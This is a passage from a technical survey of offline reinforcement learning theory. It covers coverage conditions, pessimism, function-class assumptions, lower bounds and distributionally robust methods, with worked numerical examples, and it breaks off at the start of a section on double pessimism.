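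The coefficient can also be too strict. Suppose half of the patients in a log received a dose of 1 and half a dose of 3, and we want to evaluate a dose of 2. No logged patient received it, so C_π is infinite. But if the average outcome is a linear function of the dose, the data determine the line. Jiang and Xie describe a version of the coefficient for linear functions, φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, where φ is the average feature vector under the new policy and Σ is the average of φφᵀ in the log. With the features (1, dose), it equals 1 for a dose of 2, as good as if every logged patient had received that dose, and 5 for a dose of 4. If the average outcome is not linear in the dose, the small coefficient is misleading.

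### Why one well-covered policy can be enough

In the two-action example, action B succeeded in three of its four trials. Suppose that action A now has 10,000 trials instead of 1,000, still with a 60% success rate. Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound for the mean of n independent rewards between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean is no lower than

average − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

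For δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.012 for A and 0.612 for B, so the lower bounds are 0.588 and 0.138. An algorithm that maximizes the estimate picks B, whose true success rate is 50%, while a pessimistic algorithm picks A. Even four successes in four trials would give B a lower bound of only 0.388. With 45 successes in 60 trials, the same 75% average, B's lower bound would be 0.592, and the pessimistic algorithm would pick B.

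The general argument is short. Let R(a) be the true mean of action a and L(a) its lower bound, and let â be the action with the highest lower bound. If the bounds hold, then for any other action a′,

R(â) ≥ L(â) ≥ L(a′), and so R(a′) − R(â) ≤ R(a′) − L(a′)

The shortfall relative to a′ is at most the amount by which the lower bound underestimates a′. Uncertainty about the other actions doesn't matter, so the data need to cover only one good action well. However, pessimism can lead us to miss a good action that has little data. If B's true rate were 75%, choosing A would lose 0.15.

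This is harder over many steps because the error bound above, the obvious margin for a policy's value, contains C_π, which depends on the unknown transition probabilities. Jiang and Xie describe two solutions.

The algorithm of Jin and colleagues (2020) works backward from the last step. At each step it fits a Q-function by regression and subtracts a margin, which is larger for state-action pairs with few similar examples in the log. It then uses the reduced values as targets for the step before. Lowering the next state's value can never raise the current state's value, so the estimates remain lower bounds at every step. The learned policy's value falls short of any other policy's by at most twice the discounted sum of the margins along that other policy's path.

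Xie and colleagues (2021) instead keep every candidate Q-function that fits the Bellman equation on the log to within chance error. They score each policy by the lowest value that any remaining candidate assigns to it, and choose the policy with the highest score. For any policy π′ that we might want to match, the chosen policy π̂ satisfies

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ constant · V_max/(1 − γ) · √(C_π′ · log(|F||Π|/δ)/n)

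where Π is the set of policies under consideration. Without pessimism, the bound has the largest C_π of any policy in place of C_π′. In the example with 20 successive choices, that replaces a million with 10. If the log doesn't cover the optimal policy, the guarantee still applies to the best policy that it does cover.

Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) used single-policy coverage to connect offline reinforcement learning with imitation. If the data consist entirely of an expert's decisions, the expert's coverage coefficient is 1, and it rises as the data differ more from the expert's behavior.

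Many practical algorithms take a cruder approach and penalize the learned policy for departing from the behavior policy. If doctors had chosen treatments by tossing a coin, the data would cover every treatment well, but a strong penalty would still keep the learned policy close to choosing at random. Jiang and Xie add that limiting how far the action probabilities differ at each step only controls the product of their ratios along a trajectory, which can still grow exponentially.

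### Realizability and completeness

The bounds above also depend on the set F. If there are only a few states, F can include every possible Q-function. In a large problem, the algorithm has to generalize from the states it has seen, and F might be the functions that a particular neural network can represent.

F is *realizable* if it contains the true Q-function, either that of the target policy or Q∗, the Q-function of the best policy. Realizability and enough representative data are sufficient for ordinary supervised learning. Reinforcement learning often needs a stronger condition, *Bellman completeness*. F is complete if the exact right-hand side of the Bellman equation is in F whenever the function used as the estimate for the next step is in F.

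A two-state example, adapted from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), shows what can go wrong. There is one action, every reward is zero, and both states always lead to state 2. The candidate functions in F assign w to state 1 and 2w to state 2, for any number w. The true values are zero, so F is realizable with w = 0. Half of the logged transitions start in each state, so no state's visit frequency exceeds twice its share of the log. The log can be as large as we like.

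Suppose we now run fitted Q evaluation with γ = 0.95. If the current estimate is w, the target for both states is 0.95 × 2w = 1.9w. No candidate can assign the same nonzero value to both states, so least squares gives the closest fit, which is 1.14w. Each round multiplies the error by 1.14, so after 50 rounds it is about 700 times as large.

Completeness fails here because the pair of targets (1.9w, 1.9w) is not of the form (w, 2w) unless w = 0. The smaller class containing only w = 0 is complete, and so is the larger class of all functions of the two states. Adding functions to a class can therefore break the condition that the guarantee depends on, whereas in supervised learning a richer class can always fit at least as well.

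### Limits that apply to every algorithm

A better algorithm, such as least-squares temporal differences, can solve the two-state example by finding w = 0 directly. But some lower bounds apply to every algorithm.

In 2020, Ruosong Wang, Dean Foster and Sham Kakade proved a lower bound for problems in which the value function of every policy is linear in known features and the data cover all directions in feature space well. In some of these problems, any algorithm needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of steps in an episode to estimate a policy's value with useful accuracy.

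Covering the features is a weaker requirement than covering the states, so this left open whether a small concentrability coefficient would help. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that realizability of Q∗ and good coverage of states and actions would still not be enough. Dylan Foster and colleagues confirmed this in 2021 by constructing problems with all-policy coverage and a class that contains the Q-function of every policy, where the number of samples an algorithm needs still grows with the number of states. Those two conditions alone therefore cannot guarantee learning with a number of samples independent of the number of states, as the guarantee above does.

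Adding completeness makes learning possible under all-policy coverage. It also makes learning possible under single-policy coverage if the class contains the Q-functions of all the policies under consideration, as in the method of Xie and colleagues. In the remaining case, the data cover a single policy and the class is complete and contains Q∗, but not necessarily the Q-functions of other policies. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q∗-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that these conditions are not enough. This case is the natural setting for conservative Q-learning, a widely used algorithm that lowers the estimated values of actions outside the log.

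Their counterexample has three steps and only four candidate Q-functions. There are two actions at the start. The first gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ and leads to a random state in a large group A. The second gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ + Δ, where Δ is small, and leads to a random state in a large group B. Every state in group A then leads to a final state A, and every state in group B leads to a final state B.

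Three actions are available in the final states:

| Final action | Reward in A | Reward in B |
|---|---|---|
| z | 0 | 1 |
| One of x and y | 1 | 0 |
| The other of x and y | −2 | −2 |

The log contains both first actions equally often, but z is the only final action in it. The best policy takes the first action with the higher reward and then z, for an expected return of 1.5 + Δ. This policy's concentrability coefficient is 2, so the log covers it well.

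It is hard to tell which first action leads to B. The best available reward is 1 in both final states, so Q∗ is 1 at every intermediate state, and the candidates don't show which group a state belongs to. One way to find out is to detect the difference in the first reward, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples. Another is to find an intermediate state that appears in two separately logged transitions, once as the result of a first action and once on the way to a final state. This takes on the order of the square root of the number of states, as in the birthday problem, where 23 people are enough for a likely match among 365 days. With Δ = 0.01 and a million states, the first method needs roughly 10,000 samples and the second roughly 1,000. Both numbers grow without limit as Δ shrinks and the number of states increases.

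An algorithm with too little data has to guess, and a wrong guess leads to A. In A, z gives no reward, and choosing between x and y risks losing 2. Guessing lowers the return by about 0.5 on average, however small Δ is, whereas confusing two actions whose optimal values differ by Δ usually lowers it by only Δ. In this problem the values are that close only if the policy acts optimally afterwards, and the log doesn't contain the information needed to do so in A. Logging whole trajectories would reveal the groups in this example, but Liu and colleagues give a longer version in which the data requirement can grow exponentially with the number of steps even when whole trajectories are logged.

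### Estimating well and still choosing badly

The counterexample shows that even when the data and the conditions on F narrow down the possible Q-functions, an algorithm may still be unable to choose a safe policy using those that remain.

How an algorithm applies pessimism then matters. Suppose two candidates remain for a choice between x and y. The first gives x a value of 1 and y a value of 0, and the second gives them values of 0.49 and 0.51. A common rule selects the candidate with the lowest best value, here the second, and takes that candidate's best action, y. If the first candidate is correct, this loses 1. Comparing the worst-case value of each action instead selects x, which loses at most 0.02. Methods built on Q∗ have tended to use the riskier rule because Q∗ by itself gives the value of acting optimally but not the value of an arbitrary policy.

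Liu and colleagues propose an algorithm that minimizes the worst shortfall over the remaining possibilities, giving less weight to those whose best policy the data cover poorly. The algorithm's total shortfall is at most the sum of a term for the difficulty of the decision and a term for estimation error.

They give three conditions, any of which keeps the decision term small: the best action in each state is better than the others by a clear margin; with continuous actions, the value falls off quickly enough away from the best action; or the objective includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy. For the estimation term, it is enough to have either completeness or a second function class that contains the best policy's visit ratios. A third option is a structural condition called low Bellman rank, but it requires data logged in an unusual way, with two independent transitions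 from each sampled behavior policy.

Any condition for the decision can be combined with any condition for estimation, which gives nine settings in which learning is possible. Earlier work had covered two of them. In the setting with a penalty and visit ratios, the analysis reduces the number of samples needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε². Cutting the error to a tenth then takes 100 times as much data instead of 10,000 times as much.

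The table shows the main results for methods that learn Q-functions without a model of the environment. "Yes" means that the required number of samples need not grow with the number of states.

| The class contains | The data cover | Further condition | Is learning possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q∗ | Every next state that any action could lead to | None | Yes |
| Q of every policy | All policies | None | Not in general |
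| Q∗ | All policies | Completeness | Yes |
| Q of every policy | One good policy | Completeness | Yes |
| Q∗ | The best policy | Completeness, linear class | Yes |
| Q∗ | The best policy | Completeness, general class | Not in general |
| Q∗ | The best policy | Visit ratios and a clear best action | Yes |
| Q∗ | The best policy | Visit ratios and a penalized objective | Yes |

### Good policies from wrong rewards

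Benchmark results can make offline algorithms look better at learning from rewards than they are. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained offline algorithms on standard datasets after replacing the rewards with zeros or reversing their sign. On many of the datasets, the policies still performed well when measured by the true rewards.

The two-action example shows how this can happen. Reversing the rewards here means counting each success as a failure and vice versa.

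| Rewards in the log | Trials of B | Lower bound for A | Lower bound for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 0.588 | 0.138 | A |
| All zero | 4 | −0.012 | −0.612 | A |
| Reversed | 4 | 0.388 | −0.362 | A |
| Reversed | 10,000, half successful | 0.388 | 0.488 | B |

In the first three rows, pessimism picks A because A has more data, and A happens to be the better action. In the last row, B has as much data as A, so the choice depends on the rewards, and wrong rewards lead to the wrong action.

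Over many steps, pessimism favors policies that stay among well-covered states and actions for a long time. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. For example, if the recordings of a simulated walking robot end whenever it falls, a policy that stays within the data has to keep the robot upright, whatever the reward labels are. Li and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the data, an offline algorithm learns a near-optimal and safe policy from any reward function in a given class, even if the class doesn't contain the true one.

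This robustness is useful if the reward is hard to specify and the people who collected the data mostly avoided bad decisions. But it also makes a high benchmark score weak evidence that an algorithm used the rewards to improve on the data. Li and colleagues argue that researchers should account for the effect when they interpret existing benchmarks and design new ones. A simple check is to train the same algorithm again with zero or reversed rewards. Datasets with plenty of bad behavior are a harder test because avoiding unfamiliar actions isn't enough to do well on them.

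### Conditions that are still unknown

Nobody has found a condition on the data and the function class that is both necessary and sufficient for offline learning with Q-functions. Liu and colleagues give sufficient conditions for learning with Q∗ and single-policy coverage, but they don't give a matching lower bound, which would show that their measure of difficulty is the right one. Their algorithm is also hard to run exactly. Jiang and Xie list as open the related computational problem of searching efficiently under single-policy coverage when the policies come from a separate restricted class, as is common in robotics.

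It is often unclear what "good data" means for methods that need only realizability. Least-squares temporal differences works if a certain matrix, computed from the features of successive states, is invertible. In the two-state example, this matrix is the single number 2.5 − 3γ. When γ = 0.95, it is −0.35 and the method finds the right answer. When γ = 5/6, it is zero and the method fails, even though the log and its coverage of both states are the same. Jiang and Xie note that very little is understood about this condition when the data come from a policy other than the target.

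Choosing between two candidate Q-functions is difficult without further assumptions, even when one of them is known to be correct. A 2021 method by Xie and Jiang rounds both candidates' values and groups all state-action pairs that have the same two rounded values. If values run from 0 to 10 and are rounded to steps of 0.5, there are about 400 groups, however many states there are. The method then checks which candidate better satisfies the Bellman equation fitted to the groups. But its guarantee requires the log to cover the states and actions that would occur in an artificial process, where each group behaves like an average of its members. An analyst would find this condition hard to check from a log, and a lower bound by Dylan Foster and colleagues shows that ordinary coverage can't replace it in general. The same obstacle affects choosing a neural network's architecture or an algorithm's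 settings from logged data alone.

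## Is pessimism a form of distributional robustness?

Pessimism ranks policies by a lower bound on their value, while distributionally robust optimization ranks them by their worst expected result over an *uncertainty set*, a set of distributions close to a reference such as the logged data. For a single decision, the two rankings are identical if the set is chosen suitably. The connection still holds over many steps, but the sets that allow fast computation often give lower bounds than the data require.

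### The worst reweighting of a log

Let z₁, …, zₙ be logged rewards with average z̄ and variance s². The average gives each reward a weight of 1/n. Suppose an opponent changes the weights to (1 + uᵢ)/n to make the average as low as possible. The new weights must still sum to one, so the uᵢ average zero, and they can't be negative, so each uᵢ is at least −1. The *chi-square distance* between the reweighted log and the original is the average of the uᵢ², and the opponent must keep it at or below ρ. From here on, ρ denotes the radius of a set and no longer a weight.

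The new average is

z̄ + (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ(zᵢ − z̄)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term is at least −√ρ · s. It reaches that value when uᵢ = −√ρ(zᵢ − z̄)/s, which moves weight from rewards above the average to rewards below it. The lowest possible mean is therefore

z̄ − √(ρs²)

as long as the largest reward keeps a non-negative weight, which requires √ρ(z_max − z̄) ≤ s. *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization* (2018) gives an equivalent formula and condition, and shows that the condition holds with high probability if the true variance is large enough for the sample size.

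With ρ = 3/n, the penalty is √3 (about 1.7) standard errors. In the two-action example, action A has 10,000 trials with 60% successes, so its worst case is 0.6 − √(0.0003 × 0.24), or about 0.59. Action B has three successes in four trials, so its worst case is 0.75 − √(0.75 × 0.1875) = 0.375. The opponent gets this value by cutting each success's weight from 0.25 to 0.125 and raising the failure's weight from 0.25 to 0.625. The robust choice is A, as it was with the lower confidence bounds.

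The formula can fail in two ways when data are scarce. With one success in ten trials, it gives −0.06, which is impossible for a success rate. The condition on the weights doesn't hold here, and the true worst case is zero because the opponent is allowed to remove the only success entirely. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that the true worst case is never lower than the formula's value, so this error is harmless. The second failure is more serious. If B succeeds in all four trials, the variance is zero and no reweighting changes the average, so the robust estimate is 1 and the algorithm picks B. If B's true success rate is 50%, this happens in one log out of 16.

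The earlier bounds from Hoeffding's inequality avoid this problem. They are also worst cases, but over a different set of distributions. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the amount of probability that has to be moved to turn one into the other. If the outcomes are success and failure, an opponent who can move an amount r lowers the mean by r, even if the log contains no failures. Setting r to Hoeffding's margin gives exactly the earlier bounds of 0.588 for A and 0.138 for B. The choice of distance therefore determines whether the penalty depends on the spread of the observed rewards.

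The choice among smooth distances matters less as the set shrinks. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, most of them resemble the chi-square distance near the reference distribution, so a small set defined by almost any of them has roughly the effect of a variance penalty. The robust form also has a practical advantage over penalizing the variance directly, which usually gives a non-convex problem that may have many local optima. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) points out that the worst-case loss is convex whenever the original loss is.

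### Penalizing policies that rely on a few cases

Swaminathan and Joachims used a variance penalty for offline learning in 2015. Their method, *counterfactual risk minimization*, applies to problems with one decision per case, such as choosing an advertisement for each visitor. It estimates each policy's value by inverse propensity weighting, usually with a cap on the weights, and penalizes the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. Jiang and Xie note that companies already use importance weighting for problems with one decision per case.

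The clinic's first-visit log illustrates the effect of the penalty. The estimated recovery rates below come from inverse propensity weighting, and the robust values use ρ = 3/n. Both are shown for the original log of 1,000 patients and for a log of 500 patients with the same proportions.

| Policy | Estimate | Standard deviation of weighted outcomes | Robust value, 1,000 patients | Robust value, 500 patients |
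|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.70 | 1.44 | 0.621 | 0.588 |
| Treat only severe patients | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.616 | 0.602 |

The estimate for treating everyone depends heavily on 90 treated mild patients who recovered, because each of them counts five times. With 1,000 patients, the opponent lowers their weight by 16%, and treating everyone still ranks higher. With fewer than about 800, the ranking reverses. If the log's frequencies are the true ones, this caution means five fewer recoveries per 100 patients.

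Faury and colleagues replaced the variance penalty with an explicit worst case in *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2019). They argue that an ordinary estimate can't certify a policy's performance because, by the central limit theorem, the estimate for a fixed policy from a large log is about as likely to be too optimistic as too pessimistic. The worst case over a suitable set of distributions gives a bound on the true risk that becomes reliable as the log grows. With a chi-square set, this worst case reproduces Swaminathan and Joachims' penalty.

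Both versions still require overlap. Suppose the clinic measures costs instead of recoveries, and a policy gives everyone a drug that no logged patient received. Every weight is then zero, so the estimated cost and its variance are both zero. The opponent can only reweight logged cases, which contain no information about the new drug.

### A worst case at every step

Over many steps, the uncertainty concerns the transition probabilities. In a *robust Markov decision process*, the transition model may be any member of an uncertainty set, and a policy's robust value is its lowest expected return over that set. The robust version of the Bellman equation uses the operator

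(TQ)(s, a) = min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of E[r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b)], with s′ drawn from P

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of possible next-state distributions after action a in state s, and b ranges over the next actions. If each set contains only the estimated distribution, this is the ordinary Bellman operator for the best policy.

Suppose the clinic has a long-run log of 1,000 monthly transitions, including 144 for treated mild patients and 225 for treated severe ones. We put a chi-square set with ρ = 3/n around each estimated distribution, where n is the number of records for that state and action. A mild state is always worth more than a severe one, so the opponent lowers the chance of mild illness as far as the set allows, from 0.90 to 0.857 after treating a mild patient and from 0.50 to 0.442 after treating a severe one. With γ = 0.5, the value of treating everyone falls from 1.75 to 1.64 for a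 mild patient and from 1.25 to 1.12 for a severe one.

This calculation depends on *rectangularity*, which means that the opponent can choose the worst distribution for each state-action pair independently. A weaker version requires independence only between states, so the choices for different actions in the same state can depend on one another. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that under rectangularity, the opponent's problem for a fixed policy is itself a Markov decision process, in which an "action" is a choice of next-state distributions. The usual methods therefore apply, and each application of the robust Bellman equation shrinks the error by a factor of γ.

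Without rectangularity, minimizing state by state can produce a combination that the set doesn't contain. For example, one unknown property of the illness might make the drug better for mild patients and worse for severe ones, so an opponent can't choose the worst case for both groups at once. Which group matters more depends on how often patients are in each state, and that depends on the opponent's choice. Grand-Clément gives a similar example where no policy is best for every mix of starting states.

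Finding the worst case can then be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every such problem in reasonable time. One proof starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard and involves deciding whether some route visits every town once before coming back to the start. The proof turns this into a robust evaluation problem in which the states are towns, the possible transitions are roads, and there are no decisions to make. The only reward comes from being in the starting town, so the opponent chooses transitions that delay coming back for as long as possible. For each town, the probabilities of entering it must add up to one, which links the rows of the transition matrix. Under this restriction, the return reaches a certain minimum exactly when a Hamiltonian cycle exists.

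With some uncertainty sets, memory also improves the worst-case return. Suppose one of two actions leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with no reward, after which the process returns to the start. We don't know which action is which, so the set contains two models. With γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory tosses a coin every time and has a worst-case return of 2.37. A policy that tosses a coin only the first time, and from then on takes the action that leads to the good state, gets 4.29. If the set also includes every mixture of the two models, it contains one in which both actions lead to the good state half the time, and memory no longer helps. More generally, memory isn't needed when the set is convex and rectangular, but the worst case may then be a mixture that nobody considers plausible.

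### Offline learning with robust sets

Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL*, turned this approach into an offline algorithm called Distributionally Robust Q-Iteration, or DRQI. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the next-state distribution for each state-action pair from its frequencies in the log.
2. Put an uncertainty set around each estimate, with a radius that shrinks as the number of records for that pair grows.
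3. Start with Q = 0 and apply the robust Bellman operator repeatedly.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest resulting Q.

For total variation sets, the radius is

min(1, √(max{S, 2 ln(2SA/δ)}/N(s, a)))

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N(s, a) is the number of records for the pair, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With 16 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, a pair with 1,600 records has a radius of 0.1. If it has between one and 16 records, the radius is 1 and the set contains every possible next-state distribution. Panaganti and colleagues also analyze Wasserstein, relative-entropy and chi-square sets. For the last two, they first add some imaginary observations of every next state, so that the opponent can use outcomes that the log happens to lack.

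The guarantee follows from the same argument as for pessimism with one decision, with robust values as the lower bounds. These bounds hold whenever the sets contain the true model, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. When they do, the gap between the values of the best policy and the learned policy is at most the amount by which the opponent can lower the best policy's value, plus an error that vanishes as the iterations continue. This amount depends on the radii for the pairs that the best policy visits, so single-policy coverage is enough.

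The bound is weaker than the best available. The comparison below, from Panaganti and colleagues, includes two methods that subtract a margin from the reward, one by Rashidinejad and colleagues and one by Gen Li and colleagues (2022). It also includes a method by Uehara and Sun (2021) that takes the worst case over whole transition models but has no tractable implementation. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, N is the number of logged transitions and C is the concentrability coefficient of the best policy.

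| Method | Shortfall in return, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Lower limit for any algorithm | √(S(C − 1)/((1 − γ)³N)) |
| Gen Li and colleagues | √(SC/((1 − γ)³N)), with a smaller version of C |
| Rashidinejad and colleagues | √(SC/((1 − γ)⁵N)) |
| Uehara and Sun | √(S²AC/((1 − γ)⁴N)) |
| DRQI | √(S²C/((1 − γ)⁴N)) |

Apart from the difference between C and C − 1, DRQI's bound exceeds the lower limit by a factor of √(S/(1 − γ)). With 16 states and γ = 0.99, the factor is 40. Since errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, closing the gap with more data would take 1,600 times as many transitions.

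The factor √S comes from requiring each set to contain the entire next-state distribution. The typical total variation error from estimating S probabilities is of order √(S/n), while the error from estimating the average of one fixed function of the next state is of order 1/√n. Planning uses the distribution only to average a value function. With chi-square sets, we used ρ = 3/n for a single mean, but DRQI's radius grows in proportion to S/n, so its penalty √(ρs²) is larger by a factor of order √S.

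The other factor, √(1/(1 − γ)), arises because the proof allows the value of the next state to vary over its full range at every step. The return is bounded, so its variance can't be that large at every step of a trajectory. Gen Li and colleagues use variance-based arguments to exploit this, and Panaganti and colleagues believe that similar arguments would improve their own result. A sharper proof alone may not be enough, because DRQI itself applies a penalty based on the larger radius. Reaching the lower limit would probably require a smaller set.

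A similar algorithm by Wang and colleagues (2023) has a bound that is better by a factor of √S. Panaganti and colleagues argue that this advantage comes from an error in the proof, which applies Hoeffding's inequality to the distance between whole distributions, although the inequality concerns a single average. Wang and colleagues also have a variance-based bound that matches the lower bound, but only when the dataset exceeds a size that depends on the inverse square of the rarest state-action pair's frequency. If that pair makes up one in 1,000 transitions, the dataset must contain at least on the order of a million transitions.

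The experiments used FrozenLake, a game in which the player must cross a slippery grid of 16 squares, moving in four directions, without falling into a hole. In one log, each action was the best one with probability one half and otherwise random. DRQI found the optimal policy with about 4,000 transitions, while ordinary value iteration on the estimated model failed even with 100,000, probably because in that model an untried action is equally likely to lead to any square, including the goal. DRQI did slightly worse than the method of Gen Li and colleagues and better than that of Rashidinejad and colleagues. When every state-action pair had the same number of records, DRQI did better than both, but ordinary value iteration needed the least data because there were no gaps that required caution. FrozenLake is too small to show how the methods compare in large problems.

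### Which pessimistic methods are worst cases?

*Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) says that pessimistic policies can be thought of as equivalent to distributionally robust ones. The equivalence is often exact for a single decision, but over many steps it depends on what the adversary choosing the worst-case distribution is allowed to change.

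| Pessimistic method | What the opponent changes | Limits of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Variance penalty on logged outcomes | Weights of logged cases, within a chi-square distance | Fails if a weight would become negative |
| Hoeffding margin for success or failure | Probability of success, within a total variation distance | Fails if the bound falls below zero |
| Margin subtracted from each reward | Each reward, within an interval | The reward may become impossibly low |
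| Lowest value among plausible transition models | The whole transition model | Usually not rectangular |
| Lowest value among plausible Q-functions | Rewards, linked across states by the function class | Usually not rectangular |

The correspondence in the third row holds almost by definition. Subtracting a margin m(s, a) from a reward r(s, a) gives the lowest value in the interval [r(s, a) − m(s, a), r(s, a)]. These intervals form a rectangular set, which is one reason these methods are easy to compute. But the margin usually represents uncertainty about transitions, and there may be no transition model that produces the same loss. The correspondence is closer if the margin is proportional to the standard deviation of the next state's value, as in the variance-based methods. The margin then equals the penalty from a chi-square set around the next-state distribution, apart from smaller correction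 terms.

The last row is the method of Xie and colleagues described earlier. Every candidate f is the exact Q-function of policy π in an environment with the true transitions and the reward f(s, a) − γE[f(s′, a′)], where π chooses a′. Choosing the lowest candidate therefore means choosing the worst case over these reward functions. The opponent can't choose rewards separately for each state, because a single f from the function class determines all of them.

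The choice of opponent can affect which actions are favored. As in the earlier example with wrong rewards, a method that subtracts margins without a floor favors well-covered actions even if all logged rewards are zero. A robust Markov decision process with known rewards of zero does not favor them, because every policy has a value of zero under every transition model.

Penalties for departing from the behavior policy fit the correspondence between pessimism and distributional robustness less well. A penalty of fixed strength doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, so it can't represent uncertainty due to limited data. The correspondence is also looser for uncertainty sets whose radius is fixed because they represent hidden confounders or possible changes in the environment instead of a shortage of data.

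### How much caution is necessary?

Rectangular sets let every estimate be wrong in the worst direction at once. Suppose every patient goes through all 25 stages of a treatment program, and success at each stage earns a reward of 1. The log has 100 separate records for each stage, half of them successes, so the estimated return is 12.5. With a chi-square set with ρ = 3/100 at each stage, the worst case lowers every success rate by 0.087 and the return to 10.3.

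Independent errors partly cancel, so this is much too cautious. The estimated total has a standard error of 0.25, and subtracting √3 standard errors gives 12.1. We get the same figure if the opponent has one budget of 3/100 for the sum of the chi-square distances over all stages. The penalty for 25 stages is then five times the penalty for one, rather than 25 times. The set of models within this shared budget is smaller and usually doesn't contain the true model, because the errors in 25 estimates together exceed the budget. It can still give a reliable lower bound on the return of one policy fixed in advance, but a search over many policies needs a wider margin.

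Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a shared budget is the best choice in a precise sense. They consider estimates of a policy's long-run average reward from a single logged trajectory of T steps, and call it a *disappointment* when the estimate exceeds the true value. They require the probability of disappointment to shrink at least as fast as e^(−ρT), apart from lower-order terms. Their estimate is the lowest average reward over all transition models Q that satisfy

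Σ μ(s, a) · D(Q̂(· | s, a) ‖ Q(· | s, a)) ≤ ρ

where μ(s, a) is the pair's share of the log, Q̂ is the estimated model and D is the relative entropy, a measure of how strongly the logged transitions speak against Q.

They consider estimates that depend on the log only through the frequencies of states, actions and next states, and that satisfy a mild continuity condition. They show that no other such estimate that meets the requirement is higher on any log. A matching result holds for choosing a policy. Under these conditions, the least cautious form of pessimism that is still reliable is a worst case over distributions. The result doesn't require knowing the behavior policy, but that policy must give every action some probability in every state.

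The formula also accounts for coverage, because changing the model for a pair that rarely appears in the log uses little of the budget. The opponent therefore concentrates on poorly covered pairs that the target policy visits. It can also assign probability to outcomes missing from the log, because the logged distribution is the first argument of the relative entropy. In the two-action example, if B succeeded in all four trials, a comparable radius of 1.5/n would give a worst case of 0.69 instead of 1. This is above A's bound, so the algorithm would still pick B.

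The optimal method depends on how fast the probability of disappointment must fall. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Bennouna and Van Parys that compares these speeds in problems without a sequence of decisions. Relative-entropy sets are optimal if the probability must fall exponentially, variance penalties if it may fall more slowly, and the worst case over all possibilities if it must fall faster. An analyst who accepts a fixed 5% risk is closer to the slower case, where the chi-square derivation began.

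Li and colleagues compared their estimate with a method based on visit ratios and with another robust estimate in a simulated 5 × 5 grid. The behavior policy chose one direction 90% of the time and another less than once in 1,000 steps, while the target policy chose all four directions equally often. For any given frequency of disappointment, their estimate was higher than the other two, whether the logs had 500, 1,000 or 2,000 steps. They used only 20 logs of each length, so the measured frequencies are rough.

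The proven finite-sample guarantee is uninformative for logs this short. It states that the logarithm of the disappointment probability is at most −ρT + (SA)² ln(T + 1) plus smaller terms. The grid has 25 states and four actions, so for 2,000 steps the (SA)² ln(T + 1) term is about 76,000, while ρT is at most 20 for the radii in the experiment. At the largest of these radii, the bound would become informative only after roughly 17 million steps.

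### Sets that are neither too large nor too hard

An uncertainty set with a budget shared across states isn't rectangular, because using more of the budget in one state leaves less for the others. Li and colleagues alternate between finding the worst model for the current policy and improving the policy against that model. If each worst-case problem can be solved accurately enough, the number of rounds needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε⁴. But the bound on the running time of their randomized method for finding the worst model can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

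It remains open whether some class of uncertainty sets can avoid both the excess caution of rectangular sets and this computational burden. Some structured sets come close. Panaganti and colleagues also analyze problems whose transition probabilities are linear in known features, where the opponent chooses separately for each feature rather than for each state. This links states that share features and keeps the robust Bellman equation simple, but it requires the linear model to be correct. They leave general function classes to future work.

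Grand-Clément shows that rectangularity is, in a certain sense, the weakest assumption that preserves the usual properties of dynamic programming. An efficient method for a substantially larger class of sets may therefore have to use something other than a state-by-state Bellman equation. The hardness results don't rule out such a method, because they concern the general problem, in which the uncertainty set can have any shape. The proof that Li and colleagues cite is for general polytopes, while their own set has one smooth constraint that comes directly from the log. A proof that problems with this constraint are hard, or an efficient algorithm for them, would show whether the least cautious reliable estimate is practical to compute.

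## What if the environment changes after the data were collected?

The uncertainty sets in the previous section shrink as the log grows, because they cover only sampling error. They rely on the policy acting in the same environment that produced the log. If a new strain of the illness appears, or another hospital adopts the policy, the transition probabilities change, and a longer log from the old environment doesn't help.

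Suppose a risky action succeeded 90% of the time in the old environment, where success is worth 1 and failure 0, while a safe action is always worth 0.7. If the risky action's success rate may since have fallen by up to 0.1, its worst-case expected value is 0.8 and it is still better. If the rate may have fallen by up to 0.25, the worst case is 0.65 and the safe action is better. Both conclusions hold even with unlimited data from the old environment.

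With a finite log, we also have to subtract a margin for sampling error. The table uses Hoeffding's margin with a 5% risk and assumes that 90% of the logged trials succeeded.

| Trials of the risky action | Possible fall | Sampling margin | Lower bound | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.122 | 0.678 | Safe |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.788 | Risky |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.122 | 0.528 | Safe |
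| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.638 | Safe |

If the rate may fall by 0.1, about 150 trials are enough to justify the risky action. If it may fall by 0.25, no amount of data is enough. A robust offline method therefore needs a radius for sampling error that shrinks with more data, and a separate radius for changes in the environment that does not.

### Double pessimism

Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a general algorithm:

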